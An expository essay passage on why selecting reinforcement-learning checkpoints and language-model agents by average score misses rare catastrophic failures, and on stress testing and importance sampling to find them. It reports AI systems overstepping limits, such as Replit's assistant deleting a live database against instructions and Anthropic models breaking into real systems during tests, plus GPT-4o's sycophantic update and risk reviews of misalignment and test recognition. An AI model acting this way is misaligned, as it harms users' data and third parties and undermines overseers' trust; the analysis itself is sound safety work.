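Echevarrieta and colleagues compared the rules on seven simulated control tasks, such as landing a spacecraft and making a two-legged robot walk. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common training algorithm, with 30 seeds per task. The choice of rule mattered more when training was less stable. In the lunar lander task, the current policy was typically almost as good as the best so far. In Walker2d, a walking task, it typically fell short of the best so far by 44% of the gap between the best policy and the average one.

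All three rules usually did reasonably well, but validation worked best. It found a better policy than either of the other rules in about two thirds of comparisons. When performance had dropped sharply, it beat the last policy every time and the training-data rule 92% of the time, leaving out ties. The training-data average is less reliable because it mixes episodes from several successive policies and includes the random actions that PPO uses to explore.

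"Better" here means a higher mean return over 500 fixed starting states. This is a reasonable measure of ordinary performance, and rankings based on only five episodes had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.98 with the full ranking, depending on the task. But a policy that fails once in 1,000 episodes has a 61% chance of completing 500 without failing. If it fails once and scores zero, its mean drops by only 0.2%. The experiment therefore shows which rule finds the highest mean, but not which one finds a safe policy.

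Choosing between seeds raises similar problems. In *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), agents trained with identical settings but different seeds reached about 26% to 67% of their goals in evaluation. The seed with the highest success rate during training ranked sixth in evaluation, with 53%.

Averaging over seeds can hide failures that are easy to see in individual runs. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) describes training a language model on the same task many times, changing only the seed. Most runs scored about 0.97, but about one in five fell below the required standard, and several did little better than chance. The mean lay between the two groups, where almost no run scored. Picking the best run solves this problem because the bad runs fail visibly, but it doesn't help with a policy that fails only in rare episodes.

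### Fifty checkpoints, twenty episodes each

Suppose a developer has 50 checkpoints and tests each on 20 episodes. Forty are safe and score 100 points per episode on average. The other ten are risky. They average 101 points in ordinary episodes, but in each episode they have a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrecking the robot and scoring zero. Ordinary scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, and all episodes are independent.

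Each of the ten risky checkpoints has a 2% chance of failing during its test, so the chance that at least one fails is 18%. A failure lowers that checkpoint's average by about 5 points, which effectively rules it out of selection, but the other nine risky checkpoints usually have no failures.

With 20 episodes, the standard error of each average is 5/√20, or about 1.1 points, which is larger than the one-point advantage. The advantage still affects which checkpoint is selected, because the winner comes from the top end of the distribution of averages. The table shows how the result depends on the risky checkpoints' ordinary score.

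| Ordinary score of the risky checkpoints (safe ones score 100) | Chance that the best average belongs to a risky one |
|---|---|
| 102 | 94% |
| 101 | 64% |
| 100 | 20% |
| 99 | 2% |

Risky checkpoints make up 20% of the pool. If they score the same as the others in ordinary episodes, choosing by mean return is about as safe as choosing at random. If they score a point more, choosing by mean return triples the danger, and if they score a point less, it almost eliminates the danger. The argument about hidden ruin therefore applies to checkpoints only if riskier ones tend to score higher in ordinary episodes.

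Longer tests make matters worse if the developer still looks only at the mean. With 500 episodes per checkpoint, the standard error falls to 0.22 points, and the developer almost always picks a risky checkpoint. Each risky checkpoint now has a 39% chance of failing at least once, but a single failure lowers its mean by only 0.2 points. The developer would do better to count failures. By the earlier formula for a pool of candidates, each of the 50 checkpoints needs about 6,900 clean episodes before the developer can be 95% confident that none this risky remains.

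Retesting the winner on fresh episodes would correct for the optimizer's curse in its ordinary score, but another 20 episodes would still miss the failure 98% of the time.

Like the reckless robot policy, the risky checkpoints really have the higher mean, at about 100.9 points. Choosing them is a mistake only if a wreck is much worse than its score reflects. The break-even point is a loss of 1,000 points per wreck, the reward from about ten ordinary episodes, and a new robot could easily cost more than that. In use, a robot running one of these checkpoints and performing 20 tasks a day would have a 63% chance of being wrecked within 50 days.

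A failure rate of one in 1,000 is realistic. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports about 3.6 failures per 10,000 episodes, or one in about 2,800, for a policy that controls the four-legged Go2 robot. A 20-episode test of that policy would show a failure less than 1% of the time. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) warns that ordinary random testing can miss failures entirely.

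Tests on physical robots are often even smaller. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) retested robot-arm checkpoints on the same ten object placements, and the two results for the same checkpoint differed by an average of two successes out of ten. With that much noise, a slight advantage in ordinary score hardly affects which checkpoint is picked, so the choice is close to random. This weakens any preference for risky checkpoints but doesn't make the chosen one safe.

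### Policies that collapse after one more update

The best evidence that very different policies can have equal scores comes from Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*. They collected 600 policies for simulated robots, using three training algorithms, 20 seeds per algorithm and ten checkpoints per seed. They then applied one more training update to each policy 1,000 separate times, each time starting from the original policy and using a different random batch of data. They ran each updated policy once and recorded its return.

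This gives a distribution of returns for each starting policy. Rahn and colleagues measured its *left-tail probability*, the share of updates after which the return falls below half of its most common value. Policies with similar mean returns had very different left-tail probabilities. For some, almost no updates caused such a drop, while for others up to about 10% did.

In the runs the researchers compared, successful and failing runs from the same starting policy collected reward at almost the same rate until the failing robot made a misstep. In Walker2d, the robot then fell, which ended the episode. In HalfCheetah, where a two-legged robot runs and episodes don't end early, it got stuck in a position that earned little reward, though it sometimes recovered.

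Rahn and colleagues found that ranking policies by their mean return after updates barely reflected their left-tail probability. They also found policies with similar returns but different stability within single training runs, so a developer who compares neighbouring checkpoints only by mean return could easily keep the more fragile one.

A policy trained to imitate another can match its mean return and still be much more or less stable. The researchers trained new networks to imitate existing policies and compared each copy with its original. In Walker2d, the copies' mean returns had a correlation of 0.97 with the originals', but the correlation for left-tail probabilities was only 0.22. In HalfCheetah, both correlations were above 0.97.

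Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, tried to make policies more stable during training. PPO uses a second network, called a critic, to predict future returns and judge whether an action did better than expected. They had the critic predict a distribution of returns instead of a single value, and penalized distributions with high skewness or kurtosis. The table gives the standard deviation of returns after one more update, averaged over ten seeds, so lower numbers mean greater stability. The column for rejected updates shows a method from Rahn and colleagues that discards updates leading to more fragile policies.

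| Task | Ordinary PPO | Rejected updates | Distribution only | Kurtosis penalty | Skewness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 94 | 77 | 98 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 313 | 413 | 288 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 234 | 58 | 142 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 643 | 1,246 | 196 | 227 |

The kurtosis penalty reduced the spread by 75% in Walker2D and Hopper and by 27% in Ant, but increased it by 56% in HalfCheetah, where every alternative was worse than ordinary PPO. Predicting a distribution without a penalty also made Walker2D much less stable. Jabs and colleagues suggest that the penalties help when the critic's predictions correlate only weakly with the actual variation in returns. That correlation was 0.74 in HalfCheetah and 0.20 to 0.50 in the other tasks. This explanation fits the results, but four tasks are too few to establish it.

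The standard deviation also counts unusually good results as instability, so it measures collapse less directly than the left-tail probability does. The published formula for the skewness penalty subtracts the skewness with its sign, so it penalizes rare large gains and rewards rare large losses, which is the opposite of what a developer worried about ruin would want.

In Ant, Hopper and Walker2D, the more stable policies had about the same returns as ordinary PPO policies. If fragility had raised returns substantially in these tasks, removing it should have lowered them.

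### Fragile in training, or dangerous in use?

These experiments measure what happens if training continues, but developers normally stop training a policy before deploying it. Rahn and colleagues' simulations were also deterministic, so an unchanged policy does the same thing every time it starts from the same position. A policy that collapses after 10% of updates may therefore never fail if nobody updates it. Tolerating updates also doesn't ensure that a policy can handle rare conditions, such as a patch of ice.

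The two kinds of fragility could be related, since a robot that is close to falling as it runs may be sensitive both to small changes in its network and to small disturbances in its surroundings. Rahn and colleagues suggest that such sensitivity could cause problems when a policy moves from a simulator to a real robot, but did not test this. Their results apply directly to a developer who chooses a checkpoint and then trains it further.

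The answer also depends on how researchers define fragility. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) measures how large random changes to a successful policy can be before it fails at its task. Policies trained with evolution strategies, which improve a policy by trying random variations of it, withstood changes 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as PPO policies did, depending on the threshold for failure.

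A policy's failures in use have to be measured separately from its mean return. *BlinkMimic* (2026) describes a humanoid robot trained to copy recorded human movements. The robot still failed at a few points in a few recordings after its mean return had reached the target. Failures during training did not predict these failures well, because the training policy includes random noise and differs from the final one. The developers therefore used a separate simulator with realistic conditions to test, at regular intervals, the version they intended to use. They directed 15% of the practice to the points where it failed.

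### Does a higher score go with more risk?

A higher mean return could plausibly go with either more or less risk of failure. If a task rewards speed, a faster gait earns more and may leave less room for error. Rahn and colleagues give an example with two policies for Hopper, a one-legged robot. Both had similar mean returns, but the fragile one had a curved gait that was sometimes faster and more prone to failure. However, some training runs go better than others, and a well-trained policy may be both faster and steadier. Choosing by mean return would then favour safety.

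Studies that train policies to be cautious or bold usually find a trade-off between mean return and risk. *Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains policies for a spacecraft that inspects several targets. Increasing the weight on avoiding risk from 0.1 to 0.3 reduced the probability of a loss from 10.0% to 7.5%, but also reduced the mean return. *One Risk to Rule Them All* (2022) compares two methods on a simulated currency-trading task. The method that ignored risk earned more on average but had a long tail of poor results.

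Choosing among these policies by mean return would favor the riskier ones. But the researchers created this trade-off by training some policies to give up return for safety. Policies that differ only in seed or checkpoint were not trained to differ in this way, and may differ mainly in how well training went.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026) come closer to an answer in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*. They tested several training methods on tasks with a separate safety cost, which counts violations such as entering a hazard or exceeding a speed limit. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and calculated its CVaR at 10%, the average cost of its ten worst episodes. The safety budget was 25.

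Choosing by mean return had no consistent effect on safety in their main comparison of three methods on eight tasks. The method with the highest mean return had the lowest, and therefore safest, CVaR on three tasks, the highest on two and the middle value on three. In HalfCheetah, the highest-scoring method had a mean return of 3,255 and a CVaR of 597, while another scored 2,868 with no violations. In Hopper, the highest-scoring method was also the safest, with a return of 2,877 and a CVaR of 1, while the runner-up had a return of 1,164 and a CVaR of 97.

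Low-scoring policies could also be unsafe. On a navigation task with many hazards, Tetteh and Fleming tried increasingly strict penalties for violations. Returns fell almost to zero, but the CVaR stayed above about 130, more than five times the budget. In the running and walking tasks, several methods produced policies that were both safe and high-scoring.

This evidence is still indirect because it compares training methods rather than seeds or checkpoints from one method. Most results also average only three seeds. In HalfCheetah, running too fast counts as a violation, so some link between score and violations is built into the task. The worst 10% of episodes are also far more common than a failure that occurs once in 1,000.

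The research therefore supports the claim that mean return is a poor detector of fragility, but not the stronger claim that selecting by mean return systematically favors fragility. None of these studies compared the ordinary scores of many seeds or checkpoints with their rates of rare failure in use.

### An experiment that would decide it

Researchers could run such a comparison in a simulator:

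1. Train 200 seeds on the same task with the same algorithm, keep one checkpoint from each and make no further changes to it.
2. Give each checkpoint an ordinary score by averaging 20 episodes, as a developer might.
3. Run each one on another 100,000 episodes with realistic variation in starting positions, friction and outside disturbances, and count the failures that would destroy a real robot.
4. Repeatedly draw 50 checkpoints at random, pick the one with the best ordinary score and compare its failure rate with the average for the competent checkpoints in that group.

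At a failure rate of one in 1,000, the long test would produce about 100 failures per checkpoint, enough to estimate the rate to within about 10%. For rarer failures, researchers could use importance sampling, as *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* does. This means testing dangerous situations more often than they normally occur and giving each result less weight to compensate.

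The researchers should set a minimum level of competence in advance. Rahn and colleagues point out that a very poor policy has a low left-tail probability because its return has little room to fall. Including such policies could make high scores look risky for that reason alone. If the researchers measure failure in use instead, including them can make high scores look safe, since a policy that hardly ever stays upright has a very low score and a very high failure rate. The researchers should also take only one checkpoint per seed, because checkpoints from the same run resemble one another and would make the sample look larger than it is.

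If the selected checkpoints fail more often than the other competent ones, choosing by mean return favours hidden ruin. If they fail equally often, the choice doesn't affect the risk, and if they fail less often, it offers some protection. The result may depend on the task, so the experiment should include at least one task that rewards speed and one that rewards only reaching a goal. A tail premium is more likely when speed is rewarded, because a policy can earn extra reward in every ordinary episode by moving closer to the point where it falls.

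## Are language models chosen by average scores exposed to it?

Developers of language-model agents also choose checkpoints by average score, and their tests often record only whether each task succeeded, so a rare disaster can easily go undetected. But there is little evidence so far that higher-scoring models are more prone to disasters, and some evidence suggests they are less prone.

### Choosing a terminal agent

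In *Credit Where It Matters*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained language models to do programming and other tasks by typing commands into a terminal. They regularly tested checkpoints on 54 to 65 validation tasks, depending on the model and the training data, and kept the checkpoint with the highest success rate. Keeping the last checkpoint would have been risky because one standard training method, GRPO, first improved the model and then made it worse.

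An automatic check looks at certain files and programs after each task and returns pass or fail. An agent that completes the task but also deletes an unrelated file can therefore pass.

The number of tasks is also small. An agent that does something destructive in one task out of 1,000 has a 94% chance of getting through 60 tasks without doing it. Even an ordinary success rate, measured over 60 attempts, has a standard error of up to 6.5 percentage points.

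Li and colleagues used only tasks that the model had solved in one, two or three of four attempts before reinforcement learning, because a task gives their training method no signal if every attempt has the same result. The validation tasks came from the same filtered set. If the model solves a task 95% of the time, there is an 81% chance that all four attempts succeed and the task is excluded. The validation set therefore contains few of the routine tasks that people might leave an agent to do unsupervised.

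The winning checkpoints then went through a much longer test on Terminal-Bench, a separate set of 89 tasks, with 15 attempts at each. The results show that a validation score can be misleading even about ordinary performance. In one setup, the best GRPO checkpoint succeeded in 11.1% of attempts, compared with 15.3% for the model before reinforcement learning. If someone had checked all 1,335 attempts for destructive actions and found none, the rule of three would put the rate of such actions below about 0.2% on similar tasks.

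### What a 95% success rate leaves out

An agent that succeeds at 95% of its tasks has a 36% chance (0.95 to the 20th power) of completing 20 in a row if its failures are independent. If they are dependent, the chance can be very different even though the average is still 95%. For example, if the agent always fails for 5% of users, perhaps because of unusual software, and always works for the others, 95% of users will see 20 successes in a row. If every batch of 20 tasks contains exactly one failure, no user will.

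Failures probably cluster in practice, because some users have harder tasks than others. Suppose the agent succeeds 99% of the time for half its users and 91% for the other half. A randomly chosen user then has a 48% chance of 20 successes in a row. Clustering gives more users a clean record, but their good experience is weak evidence of how the agent will work for anyone else.

Like a robot's success rate, the average score counts all failures equally, however serious. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

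Suppose one in 50 of the agent's failures is this serious, which is one task in 1,000. Someone who gives it 20 tasks has a 2% chance of a serious failure, while a company that gives it 100 tasks a day has a 95% chance of at least one within 30 days. Turning all the serious failures into successes would raise the success rate only from 95% to 95.1%, so a developer who compares success rates would hardly notice.

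### Do higher scores bring greater reliability?

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted 165 general assistant tasks from a benchmark called GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, with five runs per task. To measure how consistent the results were, they averaged

(2*p̂* − 1)²

over all tasks, where *p̂* is the share of a task's five runs that succeeded. An agent that solves 80% of the tasks every time and the others never scores 1. An agent that solves every task in four runs out of five has the same success rate but scores only 0.36.

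Their overall reliability score combines consistency, robustness to changes such as reworded instructions, and how well the model's stated confidence predicts its success. Accuracy rose substantially over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and very small ones on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to larger models having more ways to solve a task.

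The formula may be part of the reason, because a model that fails a task every time counts as perfectly consistent on it. The four attempts that Li and colleagues used to select tasks show how much this can matter. They tested models with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) on two collections of tasks, SETA and TMAX.

| Tasks and model | Solved at least once | Solved all four times | Mixed results |
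|---|---|---|---|
| SETA, smaller model | 54% | 15% | 39% |
| SETA, larger model | 80% | 36% | 43% |
| TMAX, smaller model | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| TMAX, larger model | 35% | 13% | 22% |

The larger model had a perfect record on more tasks, so it was more dependable in the sense that matters to most users. But it also had mixed results on more tasks, because it sometimes solved tasks that the smaller model always failed. On SETA, it failed at least once on more than half of the tasks it could solve. Better average scores thus brought some reliability, but less than the share of tasks solved at least once would suggest.

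Rabanser and colleagues also counted how often models broke rules on τ-bench, for example by issuing a wrong refund or not checking a customer's identity. The newest models broke far fewer rules, and each company's most capable model had the best record. This is evidence against a tail premium among these models, since choosing the higher-scoring model would usually also have meant choosing the one with fewer violations.

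The evidence is weaker for rare and severe violations. Each model had only 130 ordinary runs on τ-bench, so a model with no severe violations in those runs could still have a true rate of about 2.3%. Methods for forecasting rare behaviour from small samples might give a tighter estimate, but they need further assumptions.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide the catastrophes of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. Their separate safety score has a similar weakness. It multiplies the frequency of violations by their average severity, counting a minor violation as 0.25 and a severe one as 1, and subtracts the result from 1. An agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of tasks gets the same score, 0.99, as one that commits a minor violation in 4%. They avoid this problem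 by also reporting violations at each severity level.

Severe behaviour can also vary from run to run. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. At that rate, there is a 31% chance that this behaviour would not occur in any of five runs.

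Rarer failures may be concentrated in unusual conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models broke into real computer systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe, which gives a rate of about one in 120 million. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts, chosen because the model might have had internet access, had found three of the four cases, or about one in 47,000. Averaging over all the transcripts therefore makes the behaviour look about 2,600 times rarer than it was where the model might have had internet access.

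### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The update made the model more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's tests.

Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, comparing ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users who tried the new version, and these users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not specifically name sycophancy, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of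 these impressions alone, and chose to release it.

By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI thinks the problem came from a combination of several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B tests also relied partly on such ratings, so they were not an independent check on a model trained to earn them. The company said in its first statement about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

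OpenAI then changed its rules so that problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality can block a release even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also added tests for sycophancy, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and planned to let volunteers try some updates before release.

The case fits the pattern of hidden ruin only in part. A worse model did better on average measures, and OpenAI overruled the only warning because it was not a score. But the sycophancy was common, and OpenAI noticed it within days and could reverse it. A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because the users who tried the update liked it. The main problem was that the ratings did not reflect the harm, as with the robot whose score hardly falls when it is wrecked.

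A rare and serious harm would have been harder to find. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, by OpenAI's count. Suppose an update seriously harmed one user in 100,000. A test with 10,000 users would have a 90% chance of showing no such harm, while a full release would harm about 5,000 people. Restoring the old version would protect other users but could not undo the harm already done.

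### Judging risk when no catastrophe has happened

AI companies also have to judge the risk of catastrophes that have never occurred. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, considers whether the company's models might cause one through *misalignment*, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. One of its arguments, based partly on a clean record, is that experience with earlier models makes severe, hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. The company acknowledges that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

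In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed this part of the report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed that the risk from the models covered was probably low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on an internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

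Limited capability is better evidence of safety than a clean record alone. An investor who knows that a fund cannot borrow or sell options can rule out some kinds of ruin without waiting decades for a loss. Likewise, a model that cannot carry out a catastrophic plan is safe in that respect even if its aims are bad. But this reassurance ends when a more capable model replaces it, and the earlier model's clean record is weak evidence of what the new one would do with abilities the old one lacked.

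Evaluators also find it increasingly hard to establish what a model cannot do. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not use the results to set an upper limit on the model's capabilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it misread some subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success.

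In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about models that automate AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", although no catastrophe had occurred.

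## Can stress tests find the tail before it strikes?

Random testing is slow because most tests repeat conditions the strategy handles easily. A stress test creates conditions in which the strategy is more likely to fail. Suppose a robot policy fails only from 1% of starting positions, and fails in one of every 100 episodes that start there, or one in 10,000 overall. By the rule of three, ruling out this risk takes about 30,000 episodes without a failure if starts are random, but about 300 if every episode starts from one of those difficult positions. But the tester has to know which positions are difficult before seeing the policy fail.

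### Learning from weaker agents

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, the 2018 paper that started this line of research, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found a way to identify such conditions for trained agents. They used two simulated tasks. In one, an agent drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. In the other, an agent had to keep a humanoid body standing from a random starting pose and failed if it fell.

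The humanoid agents trained for almost 300,000 episodes. After training, the median agent of the five tested failed about once in 110,000 episodes, so even 300,000 random test episodes would have a 6.5% chance of including no failures.

The method relies on a *failure predictor*, a neural network that estimates the probability of failure from a given starting condition. It needs many examples of failure, but the finished agent rarely fails, so Uesato and colleagues used records from the agent's training, when earlier versions failed much more often. Each record included the starting condition, the outcome, how far training had progressed and how much random noise the training method added to the agent's actions.

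Failures of weak early agents can help predict where a strong agent will fail if both have trouble with the same conditions. In the simplest case, the probability of failure is *g*(*x*)*h*(*θ*), where *g* depends only on the starting condition *x* and *h* only on the agent *θ*. An early agent that fails 100 times as often as the strong one then provides examples for learning *g* 100 times as fast. An error in *h* multiplies every prediction for a given agent by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ranking of conditions.

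To search for a failure, the tester draws 10,000 random starting poses, or 1,000 tracks, runs the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats both steps until the agent fails. The table gives median results over five agents per task.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, targeted search | 5 | 33 |
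| Reduction in episodes | 198-fold | 3,100-fold |
| Time, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time, targeted search | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Time to train the predictor | 5 minutes | 70 minutes |

Even including the time to train the predictor, the search was 27 times faster for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid.

Uesato and colleagues also tried repeating the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. For the humanoid, this typically took about 10,000 episodes to find a failure. With one agent it found none, because the agent had learned to handle those poses, though it could still fall from others.

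### An unbiased estimate from biased tests

Finding a failure does not reveal how often failures will occur in normal use, and the failure rate in deliberately difficult tests is far too high. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by weighting each test. If condition *x* has probability *p*(*x*) in normal use and *q*(*x*) in the tests, its weight is

*w*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*),

and the estimated failure rate over *n* tests is

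(1/*n*) Σ *w*(*x*ᵢ)*c*ᵢ,

where *c*ᵢ is 1 if test *i* ends in failure and 0 otherwise. A condition that is ten times as common in the tests as in normal use therefore counts one tenth as much. The estimate is unbiased because multiplying by *w*(*x*) cancels *q*(*x*) and restores *p*(*x*) in the average. This requires only that the tests have some chance of including every condition in which the agent can fail.

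In the robot example, suppose a tester runs 1,000 episodes and starts half of them from the difficult positions, which make up 1% of normal use. Each episode from a difficult position has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The policy fails in about five of them, so the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.02/1,000, or one in 10,000, which is correct. Random testing would need about 50,000 episodes to produce five failures.

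Uesato and colleagues prove that the most precise estimate comes from choosing conditions in proportion to *p*(*x*)√*f*(*x*), where *f*(*x*) is the true probability of failure. In practice, the tester draws a random condition and runs it with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk. A poor predictor makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, as long as the predictor never assigns zero risk to a condition that can cause failure. To get within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time, this method needed 15,000 episodes for the humanoid, compared with 510,000 for random testing, and 750 for driving, compared with 11,000.

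An unbiased estimate of the failure rate can still be too low most of the time, just as a fund's short record usually looks too favourable. Suppose the robot also fails once in 10,000 episodes from ordinary positions, which doubles its overall failure rate to about one in 5,000. The 500 ordinary episodes in the test have a 95% chance of containing no failure, and the estimate will then typically be about half the true rate. If they contain one failure, its weight of almost 2 makes the estimate about ten times too high.

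Uesato and colleagues note that predictors trained on weaker agents usually overestimate risk, so the tests are less likely to neglect a dangerous condition. They also suggest running random tests alongside the targeted ones and using the estimate from the random tests if those find several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing.

The estimates can also help with selection. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 humanoid agents saved at regular intervals during training. In random testing, 36 never failed, so the tester could not rank them. With the targeted estimate, the tester quickly identified the weaker agents and selected an agent more than three times as robust, measured by the expected number of episodes before a failure. Robustness rose and fell during training, so a developer who kept the last agent, as some software does by default, would not have got a robust one.

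### Trucks, robots and language models

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied targeted testing to commercial self-driving truck software in a simulator. Another vehicle cut in front of the truck while the testers added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 runs, so the collision rate under those conditions is probably below about 0.15%.

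They then tried two targeted methods, with 300 test runs each. *Adaptive stress testing* trains a second agent to cause collisions and rewards it more for using errors that are likely to occur. It caused collisions in 94.6% of runs. *Diffusion-based failure sampling* repeatedly trains a generative model on the errors that brought the vehicles closest together. It caused nine collisions, in about 3% of runs.

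Neither percentage is a collision rate for real traffic. Adaptive stress testing tended to repeat one pattern of errors, which were much less likely than those in the random runs. The diffusion method found more varied errors that were about as likely as those in the random runs. In four of its nine collisions, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the other vehicle. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the driving software, so those are probably the most useful results for its developers.

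*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) improves the failure predictor by having it simulate the whole episode, including the agent's actions, instead of predicting only success or failure. With 50 tests per agent, its best version found an average of 14.5 new failures in a parking agent, 21.5 in a humanoid and 12.2 in a self-driving car, all in simulators. The best competing methods found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8. But these agents failed in 1.4% to 12.8% of ordinary test conditions, so the results don't show how well the method would find failures as rare as one in 110,000.

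For language models, the difficulty may lie in the random choice of words rather than the starting condition. A model can answer the same prompt safely thousands of times and then produce a disastrous answer. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, adjust a copy of the model so that it produces the rare output more often. They then weight each of the copy's outputs by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

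They tested this on outputs whose true probabilities they could check independently, such as the appearance of a particular word fragment. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as random sampling, even counting the work of altering the model. The estimates were still rough. With the smaller model and 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in ten million were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. Both models were small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and the method estimates the risk for only one prompt at a time. It is a promising way to measure known dangers, but it has not yet been used to estimate the chance that a leading agent will destroy someone's data.

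### Testing a fund's positions

An investor can stress-test a fund without waiting for a loss by calculating what its current positions would lose in a hypothetical crash. Suppose a fund has $10 million in cash and has sold put options on $70 million worth of a share index, with a strike price 7% below the current level. If the index is 20% lower when the options expire, the fund owes 13% of $70 million, or $9.1 million, and a fall of about 21% would ruin it. This calculation doesn't depend on the fund's track record, which may be perfect. These figures exclude the premiums the fund has collected.

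The contract must therefore require the fund to disclose its positions. If the manager could imitate put selling by trading ordinary shares, as in Lo's example, the investor also needs to know how he plans to trade as prices fall.

A scenario test also gives the size of a loss but not its probability. Investors can avoid estimating the probability by setting a limit, such as refusing any fund that would lose more than half its capital if the index fell by 20%. The fund above could meet this limit by selling fewer puts, covering only $38 million of the index. But a manager who knows the scenario could instead sell puts with a strike price 20% below the index's current level, which lose nothing in the test. The premiums on these puts are small, so he might sell enough to cover $200 million.

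| Fall in the index | Loss with $38 million of puts, strike 7% below | Loss with $200 million of puts, strike 20% below |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.1 million | $0 |
| 20% | $4.9 million | $0 |
| 25% | $6.8 million | $10 million, all the capital |
| 33% | $9.9 million | More than all the capital |

The second portfolio does better in the 20% test, but a 25% fall ruins it, while the first can survive a fall of almost 33%. An investor who ranked funds by their loss in the known scenario would choose the more fragile one. *Reverse stress testing* avoids this problem by searching for the smallest fall that would ruin each fund, much as adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely errors that would cause a collision.

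### When banks know the test

Bank regulators face the same problem on a much larger scale. Every year, the Federal Reserve estimates how banks with at least $100 billion in assets would fare in a severe recession. The projected losses help determine each bank's *stress capital buffer*, the capital it must hold above the ordinary minimum.

Banks had long wanted to know more about how the Fed's stress test works. According to Hintze (2026), plaintiffs in a 2024 lawsuit complained that the Fed's opaque models produced volatile results. The following year, the Federal Reserve (2025) invited public comment on the models and proposed an annual process for disclosing and reviewing them.

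Michael Barr, a member of the Fed's board, opposed the plan to publish the stress-test models. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025), he expects banks to buy riskier assets wherever the published models underestimate the risk. He also expects them to make their balance sheets look safer for the test and to adopt temporary hedges they could not realistically maintain in a crisis. If many banks buy the same favourably treated assets, the test could create a risk they all share.

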